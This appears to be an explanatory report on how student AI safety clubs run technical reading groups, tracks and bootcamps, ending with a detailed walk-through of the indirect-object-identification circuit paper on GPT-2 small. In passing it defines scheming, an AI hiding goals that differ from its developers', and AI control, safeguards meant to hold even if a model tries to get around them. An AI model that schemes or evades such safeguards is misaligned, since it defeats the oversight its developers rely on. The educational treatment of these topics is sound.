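# Advanced technical reading groups and workshops run by student AI safety groups

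## What comes after the introductory fellowship

A student AI safety group is a university club whose members study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Social events and short courses make up most of a typical term. AI Safety Purdue (2026), for example, began the autumn with weekly socials and separate programmes on general AI safety, policy and technical work.

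Student AI safety groups are spreading quickly from a small base. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project that looks for students willing to start new ones, has by its own count found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Kairos (2026), which funds and mentors student organisers, reports that its support programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100.

People usually join through an introductory fellowship, a discussion course of about eight weeks on the main arguments and research areas of AI safety. At MIT, sections of about ten fellows meet for two hours a week over dinner with two facilitators, and MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* (2026) promises no work outside the meetings. The spring syllabus in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers, in order, the pace of AI development, how a system can learn the wrong goal, threat models, technical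 remedies, law and policy, and careers. Other universities teach much the same material. TAISI (2025), the Toronto group, uses a near copy of the course published online by BlueDot, an AI safety training provider. AI Safety UCI (2026), at the University of California, Irvine, presents its version as a "first step" towards a technical research career. Entry requirements vary more than content does. MIT requires no background, while Harvard's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* expects participants to know basic machine learning concepts and often has them read research papers.

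Introductory fellowships have no assignments to mark, so the best clue to what graduates still cannot do is what the groups teach them next. CAIAC, Columbia's student club, designed the course described in *Advanced Technical Fellowship* (2026) mainly for people who have just finished its introductory fellowship. Participants build neural networks from scratch, and CAIAC does not assume that applicants have used PyTorch, a standard programming library for such work. According to *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), the Oxford AI Safety Initiative treats a completed fellowship as enough AI safety background for its bootcamp but also asks for Python and linear algebra. MIT's group sends students to a bootcamp so that they can learn to replicate machine-learning papers.

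A fellowship graduate can probably explain why researchers worry about deceptive AI and name the main lines of work against it. The fellowship does not teach fellows to write the code that trains a network, rerun a published experiment, or test whether the result supports the paper's claim. This is an inference about the course, and some fellows are computer science graduate students who had these skills before they started.

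### Three advanced formats

The addition that takes the fewest resources is a technical reading group, a recurring meeting where people who already know some machine learning read and discuss research papers. In summer 2026, CAIAC ran a paper club in Lower Manhattan that met for two hours every Saturday, with brunch, and was led by members and alumni with research experience (CAIAC, 2026). It asked applicants to be familiar with deep neural networks and the standard ways of training them, but told technically minded people without the usual preparation to apply anyway.

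A technical track is a multi-week programme that adds coding exercises to the readings and has a machine-learning or programming prerequisite. A current example is Columbia's Advanced Technical Fellowship, which ran for eight weeks in spring 2026, with a ninety-minute meeting each week and about three hours of independent work. Participants built neural networks and covered interpretability and evaluations, both explained below. CAIAC supplied the computing power and steered applicants who already had PyTorch and research experience towards its research groups instead.

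Workshops and bootcamps compress the work into days or weeks. A weekend workshop lasts two or three days and combines talks, discussion and sometimes coding. AISST, Harvard's student group, runs such weekends with MIT's group. A bootcamp is a full-time course of one to five weeks built on coding exercises. Oxford's ARBOx4 ran from 28 June to 10 July 2026, with lectures in the morning and pair-programming in the afternoon. Its syllabus was a shortened version of that of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a London bootcamp whose public exercises many student groups reuse. Participants were to build GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and replicate a paper or two. For the 2025 edition, OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025) gave a well-known interpretability paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, as an example of a paper participants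 might replicate.

The formats differ most in how many hours they take. MIT's introductory fellowship takes about 16 hours. Columbia's technical track takes 36 if participants do the independent work. Two weeks at Oxford take roughly 80, assuming eight-hour weekdays. Even the longest is much shorter than a university degree, which is one reason to ask what level a student can reach through these programs.

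### The concepts these programmes use

A **neural network** is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, so text and images are converted to numbers first. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

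**Training** sets the weights. The network starts with random values and makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. Each weight moves a little that way:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, w is the weight, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating the step over many small random batches of examples is called stochastic gradient descent. Harvard's introductory fellowship and Columbia's paper club both expect applicants to know it.

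A **transformer** is the neural network behind today's large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. At the end it assigns a probability to each possible next token. **Attention heads** move most of the information that passes between tokens. For each token, a head compares that token with itself and every earlier token, giving each a score. It turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, then combines information from those tokens in those proportions. In the sentence "Marie lost her keys", a head working on "her" might put most of its weight on "Marie". GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough for a student to examine one at a time.

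In **reinforcement learning**, a system acts and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Chatbot developers use a variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning can fail through goal misgeneralization, which AISST's *Technical Papers* defines as an agent keeping its abilities in unfamiliar situations while pursuing the wrong goal. Evaluations, or evals, test what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously.

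Engineers do not choose what each weight in a model does, so they cannot just look up why the model gave an answer. **Interpretability** research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. *Technical Paper Reading Group Week 4* (2025), a session notice from the University of British Columbia, says the mechanistic branch aims to reverse engineer the model's circuits. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. A common method is to switch off one attention head, or swap its output for the output it gives on a different text, and see how the model's answers change.

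**Scalable oversight** is research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as tasks exceed their abilities. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who could not settle the question alone. Work on weak-to-strong generalization trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker one to test whether the stronger model can outperform the weaker one. Both topics appear in MIT's introductory syllabus.

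### What counts as research-level understanding

Knowing these terms is enough to follow a discussion, but research-level understanding requires more. Student groups have no standard test for it, so a working definition is the ability to explain a paper's method, reproduce a central result, find the paper's weakest inference and propose a worthwhile next experiment.

Being able to explain, reproduce, criticise and extend research is close to what a university department asks of doctoral students. John Hewitt's goal for *COMS 6975*, a Columbia PhD seminar on the interpretability and alignment of language models, is "synthesizing, critiquing, and extending" research. The seminar opens with three weeks of intensive review of the mathematics and the technical side of the models before students present papers for the class to assess. Hewitt's goal doesn't include reproducing results, which is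 the target of MIT's bootcamp.

Suppose a paper finds that a small model makes more pronoun errors when researchers switch off one attention head, and concludes that this head links pronouns to names. To *explain* the paper, a student has to say exactly what the researchers switched off, which sentences they used, and how they counted errors. To *reproduce* it, the student loads the same model, writes code to switch off the head, and gets a similar rise in errors. To *criticise* it, the student might point out that switching off any head could do comparable damage, in which case the rise proves little about this one. To *extend* it, the student designs an experiment whose result would change a sensible reader's mind. That takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time.

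A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone can rerun published code without understanding why the experiment was designed that way, and someone who criticises papers well may never have trained a model. Among the advanced formats, discussion gives practice mostly in explaining and criticising, and coding exercises mostly in reproducing.

### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

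To offer any of this, a group needs its organisers' time, which the introductory fellowship also needs. In the best-documented case, an early one, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly at the start of autumn 2022 to read papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Three months later there were two large organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team (now AISST) and MIT AI Alignment. Their organisers described this growth in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published that December.

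Over 230 people applied for the introductory fellowship, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly sections. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote. The organisers had meant to spend more of the term on machine-learning training and research support, but they had more strong applicants than they expected and spent the time on the fellowship instead, mostly deliberately. Several of them worked close to full time on the groups.

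Among their mistakes, they listed focusing too much on introductory programmes and too little on machine-learning engineering and advanced reading groups for experienced members. MIT's group did not hold advanced meetings for its committed members until late in the term, and the organisers thought this had made it harder to form a close community like Harvard's. A research programme that paired 20 students with mentors started only in late October, so most of the students did little research. In a comment on the post, one organiser added that most full members had been too busy for the research programme and that few met the high bar for leading an introductory section. That left them with the weekly members' meeting and the end-of-semester retreats.

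Organisers have little reason to invent such a failing, so their admission is more credible than the successes they claim alongside it. It is harder to say what harm the neglect did. MIT's programmes lost far more participants than Harvard's, but the organisers offered several possible causes, including the late start, the lack of an office and an MIT-specific dislike of the reading-group format, and could not separate their effects.

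Some details in the post suggest that even some beginners want harder material. Many fellows named recent interpretability work as their favourite part of the course, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. An organiser from the University of Southern California said that students there seemed to prefer the coding assignments, though this was an impression formed before survey results were in. The Harvard and MIT organiser who replied acknowledged that separating coding from the introductory course might have been a mistake. An advanced reading group at MIT on the science of deep learning did work on a small scale, keeping about eight active participants and producing research ideas, but it attracted fewer newcomers than the organisers had hoped.

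### What MIT's group offers members in 2026

By September 2026, ordinary membership included much of what the organisers had lacked four years earlier. MIT's meetings had moved from classroom to classroom in 2022, but members now have an office open around the clock, with computing power and research tools. They meet weekly to discuss current research. For coding, MIT AI Alignment runs ARENA with hired teaching assistants who help participants when they are stuck on exercises. Members also talk in small groups with visiting researchers, recently from OpenAI, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some help run the group's workshops and hackathons.

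MIT AI Alignment claims on its website to have over 300 active members, more than 1,300 people in its online chat community and 43 papers by members and alumni. But the university's directory of student organisations lists 127 members. The directory may leave out people from outside MIT, whom the group admits if they live in the Boston area.

Students can apply if they have finished the fellowship or have equivalent experience, such as earlier safety research, but finishing the fellowship does not guarantee a place. The application takes about an hour and includes a technical portion. The group's executive board decides each case individually.

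## How a technical paper-reading group works

In a technical reading group, someone chooses a paper, members prepare and read it, one or more of them present it, and everyone discusses it. Careful groups also write down what nobody understood. Organisers arrange these steps in very different ways.

UBC AI Safety, the student club at the University of British Columbia, announced a fortnightly group in *F2025 - Technical Paper Reading Group Week 1* (2025). Its members read a short primer at home, then look at several papers together. At Carnegie Mellon, the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) followed a fixed list of topics for eight weeks. Princeton's *Advanced Reading Group* (2024) set aside about half of each meeting for silent reading. Anyone could join an online group through *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading group* (2023), and its members voted each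 week on what to read next.

| Group | Meetings | Choice of reading | When members read |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC AI Safety | Every two weeks | One topic per session, after a first meeting about members' interests | Primer at home, several papers at the meeting |
| Carnegie AI Safety Initiative | Eight weeks, two hours each | Fixed sequence | At the meeting |
| Princeton's *Advanced Reading Group* | Weekly, about 90 minutes | Weekly choice from a list | At the meeting, for about 45 minutes |
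| *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading group* | Weekly, about an hour | Vote on four or five papers | At home |

Princeton AI Alignment may have dropped its 2024 format. It was still advertising an advanced reading group in September 2025, but by February 2026 its website offered an "Advanced Fellowship" instead, in which students also read research papers. Neither version describes the meetings. A template website for other student groups repeats the 2024 format almost word for word, but calls for general AI safety knowledge instead of machine learning.

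### Choosing the paper

The Harvard and MIT organisers chose readings for their 2022 members' meetings week by week. Usually someone said in the group chat that they wanted to read a certain paper, often one that had come out in the past week. In a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, an organiser said the method had worked partly through luck. He thought most of the value came from gathering people who already took the danger from AI seriously and knew roughly what an introductory fellowship teaches. He advised groups without such members to follow a more structured programme.

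This is one organiser's opinion, and he had no other group to compare with his own, but the reasoning is sound. New papers are written for readers who know the older ones, and members with a common background can fill in the gaps for each other. A week-old paper also has no replications and few published criticisms to help a group that gets stuck.

A fixed sequence of sessions teaches members the background before they need it. At Carnegie Mellon, the session on RLHF came in February and the one on scalable oversight in March, so members had studied human feedback before they discussed its limits. The programme opened with the basics of AI and AI safety and borrowed from BlueDot's course, so it was partly an introductory course. A fixed sequence cannot make room for an important new paper, and anyone who misses a week falls behind. No agendas are posted between 14 February and 14 March. If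 the group did not meet in that time, members may have forgotten material that the next session relied on.

Voting on papers gives members a say but leaves nobody responsible for how the papers fit together. Colin Raffel let students in a graduate seminar at the University of North Carolina vote on a long list, and some of the winning papers repeated one another. In *role playing seminar* (2021), written with Alec Jacobson of the University of Toronto, he calls the vote a mistake and recommends that the teacher curate the list.

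Two other groups have kept the vote but avoided this problem. A research lab at MIT votes on a theme, then spends a few weeks on papers and textbook chapters about it (MIT CSAIL, *Reading Group*, 2026). At the University of Victoria in Canada, UVic AI Club's *AI Ethics Reading Group* once had each member skim a few readings, pitch them to the others and help choose one to read in full the next week. This takes up a meeting, but someone has skimmed each reading before the group commits to it.

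### Preparing

UBC AI Safety's organisers asked for little preparation. Before a session on scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides that its goals differ from its developers', they recommended a 30-minute blog post, also available as audio, that summarised a long report on the subject. Before a session on scalable oversight, they recommended a BlueDot primer to anyone able to read it. The meetings were open to people with no experience, and a separate document listed the background that would help them.

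Primers are short enough that busy students may read them, but a member might read only the primer. Summaries usually leave out the experimental details needed to find a paper's weakest inference. Covering several papers in one evening makes this worse, because there is little time to read any of them closely.

Medical schools have tried stronger measures in their journal clubs, regular meetings where students or doctors discuss a research article. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of journal clubs in undergraduate medicine* (Bello and Grant, 2023) describes clubs that used online quizzes, graded written work and short lectures to make sure students came prepared. Students in one study disliked the written assignment, and a voluntary club cannot grade its members.

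The short lecture looks more promising. In the only randomised trial in the review, all 50 third-year medical students attended a journal club, but only some also heard a lecture on the basic science behind the paper. Those students learned the basic science and still remembered it three months later. The researchers found no similar retention of the clinical knowledge that the discussion was meant to teach. Since both groups attended the club, the trial tested only the effect of the lecture. For an AI safety group, the result suggests that a twenty-minute whiteboard talk on how attention heads work might be better preparation than another blog post.

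### Reading at the meeting or at home

In 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups moved the introductory fellowship's reading from home into the meetings, which they lengthened from 90 minutes to two hours. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that this led to much better comprehension and discussion. The groups thought people might have been rushing through the readings at home, and that discussion was easier with the text fresh in everyone's mind. They had heard concerns that longer meetings would tire people out, but did not see this happen, perhaps because participants alternated between reading and talking. MIT AI Alignment still runs its introductory fellowship without homework.

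The 2022 organisers did not test comprehension, so the improvement is their impression. Their fellowship had other advantages. Nearly all the facilitators had done research on the topic they taught, and the organisers replaced readings that early sections found unhelpful. Most importantly, the texts were introductory, and the organisers had picked them for being easy to follow.

Reading at the meeting probably does not work for a long mathematical paper. Reading 30 pages in 45 minutes leaves 90 seconds per page, which may be enough for a clear essay on AI risk but not for a proof. The online interpretability group once chose a paper on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more. Calculating them involves inverting an enormous matrix of second derivatives, and a reader who does not see where the matrix comes from cannot judge the shortcuts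 researchers use to approximate it. If everyone is reading silently, that reader stays stuck until the discussion begins. Reading speeds also differ more on hard material, so the fastest members may finish long before the slowest reach the main result.

Princeton's organisers allowed for some of this by letting the split between reading and discussion vary with the difficulty of the paper. Groups can also spread difficult material over more than one meeting. In spring 2025, a machine-learning club at Purdue University spent two *Reading Group* meetings on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest cost. A group could also have members read the definitions and main result at home, then work through one derivation together at the meeting, so that they have help where they most need it.

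### Presenting

Usually, one person explains the paper to everyone else. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Evals*, an online club on evaluations, the presenter speaks for up to 20 minutes and the group then talks for 40. Participants can suggest papers and volunteer to present them, and in some weeks a paper's author presents.

Jacobson and Raffel criticise this format. Students who are not presenting tend to stop preparing, and they learn to ask questions that fit any paper, such as how efficient the method is. Presenters then notice that few people are listening and stop analysing the paper. The two teachers write that, at best, a class gets a basic overview of a list of papers.

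In a Copenhagen study, *Can MSc student attendance at a PhD-level journal club improve scientific reading skills?*, Waterton interviewed three master's students in geology before and after they joined a journal club run by doctoral students. All three liked the opening presentation best, and two said this was because they heard a summary from someone who knew the subject. A student presenting outside their own field cannot give that kind of summary. The paper's author can, and the online interpretability group sometimes invited authors, but members may be reluctant to criticize a paper in front of the person who wrote it.

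### Giving each reader a role

Jacobson and Raffel's alternative is to have everyone read the same paper with a different job to do. They used seven roles, which rotate from session to session:

- The **peer reviewer** completes a real conference's review form and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.
- The **archaeologist** finds one older paper that influenced it and one newer paper that cites it.
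- The **academic researcher** proposes a follow-up project that would be impossible without it.
- The **industry practitioner** argues for using the method in a product.
- The **hacker** writes a small working version of the method and shows it to the class.
- The **private investigator** looks into an author's background and what led them to the work.
- The **social impact assessor** looks for benefits and harms that the paper overlooks.

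Three of these roles closely match parts of research-level understanding. The reviewer has to criticise the paper, the hacker has to reproduce part of it, and the researcher has to extend it. Hackers may borrow supporting code, but they may not simply download and run the authors' program.

Jacobson's classes lasted 110 minutes and usually opened with every student offering a new title for the paper or an experiment it should have included. The conversation then moved between roles in whatever order came naturally, with the hacker's demonstration about halfway through. Raffel had 26 students, too many for everyone to speak, so he put them in small groups that took turns presenting. Students who weren't presenting had to submit a question or comment.

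When Jacobson gave students the role of judging a paper's effect on society, most gave much the same answer whatever the paper was about. The hacker's job took so much time that it counted double, and each student did it only once a term. Jacobson suggests avoiding papers that need private data or a very complicated system, which would rule out many experiments on the largest AI models. Raffel's students told him they would have liked to hear his own opinion more often, which would be harder to arrange in a student group without an expert.

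The evidence that the format works is informal. The two teachers and an earlier colleague had run it four times, students praised it in course evaluations, and the teachers thought the analysis went much deeper than in ordinary seminars. They did not compare it with a conventionally taught class. They also point out that their graduate students had more experience than undergraduates and had often chosen the course because it matched their research.

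Other teachers have since adopted shorter versions. In the University of Washington's *Discussions*, one reviewer argues for accepting the paper and another for rejecting it, while an "archaeologist" places it in the literature and a discussion leader runs the debate. *Role Playing Discussion* (2025) describes a course on evaluating machine learning that switched to roles because its teacher accepted the argument that discussions fade when listeners have nothing to do. *What is the role playing method?* describes an informal reading group that made the roles optional so that people can come just to listen. This suits volunteers, but it brings back the passive audience that the roles were meant to prevent.

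Members who play the reviewer may still write poor reviews, but they can check their work against an expert's. *Experiences with Research Processes in an Undergraduate Theory of Computing Course* (2023) describes a computer science course in which each student refereed two papers by classmates and scored them from −3 (strong reject) to +3 (strong accept). Part of the grade depended on how close the student's score came to the instructor's. A student group has no instructor, but some machine-learning conferences publish their referees' reports, so members could write their own reviews first and then read the reports to see which flaws they had missed.

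### Discussing

A discussion needs enough people to produce disagreement but few enough that everyone can speak. UBC's event pages list an average of 9.5 people per session, with 15 at the opening session, 11 for scheming, 5 for evaluations, 9 for interpretability, 7 for scalable oversight and 10 for AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. These are the site's totals of who "went", and they may include people who registered but didn't come.

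MIT's 2022 group on the science of deep learning was about the same size. Groups for the wider public can be a little larger: a meeting in Montréal, *AI Safety Papers We Love #1*, is listed with 14 people, and one in Zürich, *Paper Reading Group* (2026), with 16. Five people, as in UBC's third session, are too few for seven roles, and it matters a lot if two of them haven't read the paper. One reader of the Harvard and MIT update wondered whether sections of ten were too large and had contributed to the dropout rate, though nobody tested this.

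Bello and Grant found that students were unhappy with both of the journal clubs that met for more than two hours. Two clubs are a small sample, but every AI safety group in the table above that lists a meeting length meets for two hours or less.

Without a plan, people often discuss whether they like a paper's conclusion and never get to its evidence. Nurses interviewed for *Professional experiences with journal club implementation in postgraduate nursing* (2025) recommended using the same list of questions for every article, and said that passive lectures made them lose interest. For a machine-learning paper, the questions might be what the researchers changed, what they compared it with, and what result would have proved them wrong. The whole group can still agree on the same misreading if nobody present knows enough to correct it.

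### Recording what nobody understood

Keeping a record of the discussion is the easiest step to skip. The online interpretability group recorded some of its sessions and transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software. The transcripts help people who missed a meeting, but they don't include questions that participants were too embarrassed to ask.

All three geology students in Waterton's interviews said they were comfortable reading scientific articles but could not judge whether an article was any good. A student who feels comfortable has no obvious reason to speak up, which suggests that a group should ask directly. After the journal club, one of the students said the discussion could help show when confusion came from bad writing rather than from the reader.

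Reading groups could copy the part of the theory of computing course's review form where each student rates, from 1 to 5, how well they understood the paper. If members did this privately before the discussion, the organiser would know when most of them hadn't followed it. The group could then write down the two or three steps nobody could explain, give each one to a member to look up, and start the next meeting with the answers. None of the groups described here advertises anything like this.

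### What research on journal clubs finds

Researchers have studied paper-reading groups far more in medicine than in AI safety. Bello and Grant found 15 studies of journal clubs for medical students, published between 2010 and 2020. All seven studies that assessed knowledge reported an improvement. In one, students' confidence in appraising articles rose from a median of 2 to 4 on a five-point scale.

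The quality of these studies is poor. Bello and Grant could score 14 of them for quality, and the average was 8.3 out of 18. Ten of the 14 looked at one group of students at one point in time. Two-thirds of the outcomes were students' own reports, and only one came from a knowledge test. No study showed that students later used evidence better in their work. Bello and Grant nevertheless conclude that journal clubs are effective, which is more than this evidence can support. Teachers chose the articles in eight of the 13 studies that reported who did, so most of these clubs had expert help that a student group may lack.

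Randomised trials are less encouraging. Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd (2020) combined five of them, with 378 participants, in *The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals*. They compared knowledge scores using the standardised mean difference:

d = (average score in journal clubs − average score in other teaching) / standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary, makes it possible to combine trials that used different tests. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.15 would put the average journal-club member ahead of about 56% of the people taught in other ways. Since the interval includes zero, journal clubs may have had no advantage over other kinds of teaching, though people may still have learned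 from them.

The findings are weaker still for critical appraisal, the ability to judge how far a study's methods support its conclusions. *Model for implementation of a modern journal club in medical physics residency programs* describes an early randomised trial with trainee doctors. Those in the journal club reported better reading habits and gained clinical knowledge, but did not get better at appraising papers. *Research-based education in undergraduate occupational therapy and physiotherapy education programmes* (2022) reviews a wider set of studies, only some of which report better appraisal.

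Students are more optimistic. Jones and Morgan (2024), in *Journal clubs as an effective pedagogical tool to enhance academic literacy*, report that 84.6% of the students they surveyed thought a journal club had improved their understanding of how to appraise research. *Effectiveness of extracurricular journal clubs on pharmacy students' learning of evidence-based medicine* (2015) describes the club most like an AI safety group, a voluntary one that pharmacy students ran themselves. Between 25 and 50 people came to each of its eight sessions, but only 28 filled in the questionnaire, and 57% of them said they could appraise a paper in good time. People who enjoyed the club were probably more likely to answer, and nobody tested whether they could do what they said.

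These results may not fully apply to machine learning. Clinical trials are similar enough that medical students can learn a checklist that works for many papers, while AI safety papers range from proofs to experiments on a single model. But AI safety students can often check a claim about a small model by running the code, an option medical students don't have with a drug trial. Reading groups miss this advantage if they never give anyone the hacker's job.

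It is also unclear how much people improve with practice. *Active Learning Through Journal Clubs in Pharmacy Education* (2026) notes that few studies have followed students through repeated journal clubs. An AI safety group could measure improvement with little effort by asking members to review an unfamiliar paper in the first week and another in the last, then having an outside researcher mark the reviews without knowing which came first.

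## Reading an interpretability paper and a scalable oversight paper

How much a group learns from a paper depends partly on the paper. Two examples, one from interpretability and one from scalable oversight, show what members can work out by reading carefully and when they need code, more background or help from someone who knows the field.

The interpretability paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), is an early classic that explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names when it completes a sentence. Bau Lab's teaching notes, *Circuit Discovery*, describe the first author, Kevin Wang, as a Harvard freshman who did the work at Redwood Research. His co-authors included Redwood's chief technology officer and a Berkeley professor, so the paper is evidence of what a first-year student can do inside a research lab, but provides little evidence of what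 students can do alone.

### The task and its score

In the paper, the model should complete each unfinished sentence with the correct name. For example, it should continue "When Mary and John got to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). They made their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. A simple rule, outputting the name that appears only once, solves the task.

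GPT-2 small gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(logit of that token) / (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. The long sum is the same for both names, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit of Mary − logit of John)

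If the difference is zero, the model gives the two names equal probability. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size on a single sentence would make the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because most of the remaining probability goes to words that are neither name. A group that misses this could misjudge its own replication. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, which looks like a failure to reproduce 99.3%. The figures probably differ because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while a stricter test also counts a mistake when a third word scores highest.

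### Activation patching

The logit difference measures how well the model does the task, but it does not show which attention heads do the work. Activation patching tests this by copying one component's output from one run of the model into another. The simplest version has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves each head's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a similar sentence with a different answer. In the example above, "Mary gave a drink to" could replace "John gave a drink to".
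3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the saved output from the clean run.

The researcher then calculates how much of the original behaviour came back:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. Suppose this difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The recovered fraction is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so restoring this one head reverses 60% of the drop from the clean run to the corrupted run. The fractions for the heads need not add up to one, because heads affect each other.

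Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying corrupted outputs into the clean run and measuring the damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how patching in each direction can reveal different heads. If a task needs both of two heads, breaking either one does damage, but restoring only one helps little. If either head is enough, restoring one helps, but breaking one does nothing because the other still works. A group that patches in only one direction may therefore miss part of the circuit.

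### Tracing the circuit

Wang and colleagues used a narrower method called path patching, which changes only what one head sends to a chosen destination. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and patched in outputs from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. That sentence has no single right answer because no name repeats.

The researchers started at the model's output and worked backwards. Three heads in the later layers contributed most to the right answer. On average, these heads directed 59% of their attention to the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers fed the heads many names and looked at what the heads would write to the output. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads Name Movers.

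The next step was to find out why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not John. Path patching identified four earlier heads that steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. Those four heads depend on others that detect the repetition. The overall mechanism is close to a simple rule of finding the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other one.

When the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Students who switch off a head and see no change might therefore wrongly conclude that the head does nothing.

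The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It leaves out the model's other main component, the layers that process each token separately between the attention layers. The researchers did not study these layers in detail, but found that GPT-2 small could not do the task when they knocked out all but the first. Members who read only the abstract might think that the 26 heads can do the task alone.

### Two meanings of 87%

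The researchers tested the circuit by knocking out every head outside it, a test they call faithfulness. The average logit difference dropped from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

This percentage differs from a recovered fraction because it doesn't subtract a corrupted baseline. The two would be equal only if the baseline were zero. With a hypothetical baseline of 1, the recovered fraction would be (3.10 − 1) / (3.56 − 1), or 82%.

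Faithfulness also cannot detect missing backups, so the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared their behavior. The two still behaved alike when the researchers chose heads at random or by group. But when they searched for the most damaging combination, the gap reached 3.09, which is also 87% of 3.56. A group that skims the results could easily confuse this 87%, which is a serious failure, with the earlier, reassuring one.

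The paper also gives another reason for caution about faithfulness scores, because a less complete explanation got the better score if both figures are on the same scale. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a gap of 0.1 from the full model, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 small would fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentioned John again had no such effect. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

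### Changing the knockout changes the score

Knocking out a head means replacing its output, and researchers have to choose the replacement. They can use zeros, but later layers may depend on the head's usual output. They can use the head's average output over a set of reference sentences, which removes only the information that varies between those sentences. Or they can resample, which means using the head's output on one other sentence. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three names.

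*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different scores. Knocking out individual connections between components, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Even the number of reference sentences and the order of the two names affected the score.

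The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each sentence, they found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

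Miller and colleagues argue that different knockouts test different tasks, so no single method is correct for all of them. They show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because its weights came from a compiled program. One of its connections carried only information about each token's position. Setting that connection to zero destroyed the information, so it had to be part of the circuit. Resampling it changed nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so by that test it was not part of the circuit. For IOI, replacing values with zeros tests the whole process, including the decision to output a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests only the choice between names.

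They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices. A group should not assume that a circuit with 90% faithfulness in one paper is better than one with 80% in another.

### The model's mistakes

A newer criticism applies even if everyone agrees on the knockout. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small made only 884 mistakes on 100,000 IOI sentences. A one-line program that always outputs the unrepeated name would therefore agree with GPT-2 small 99.1% of the time without explaining anything about how the model works.

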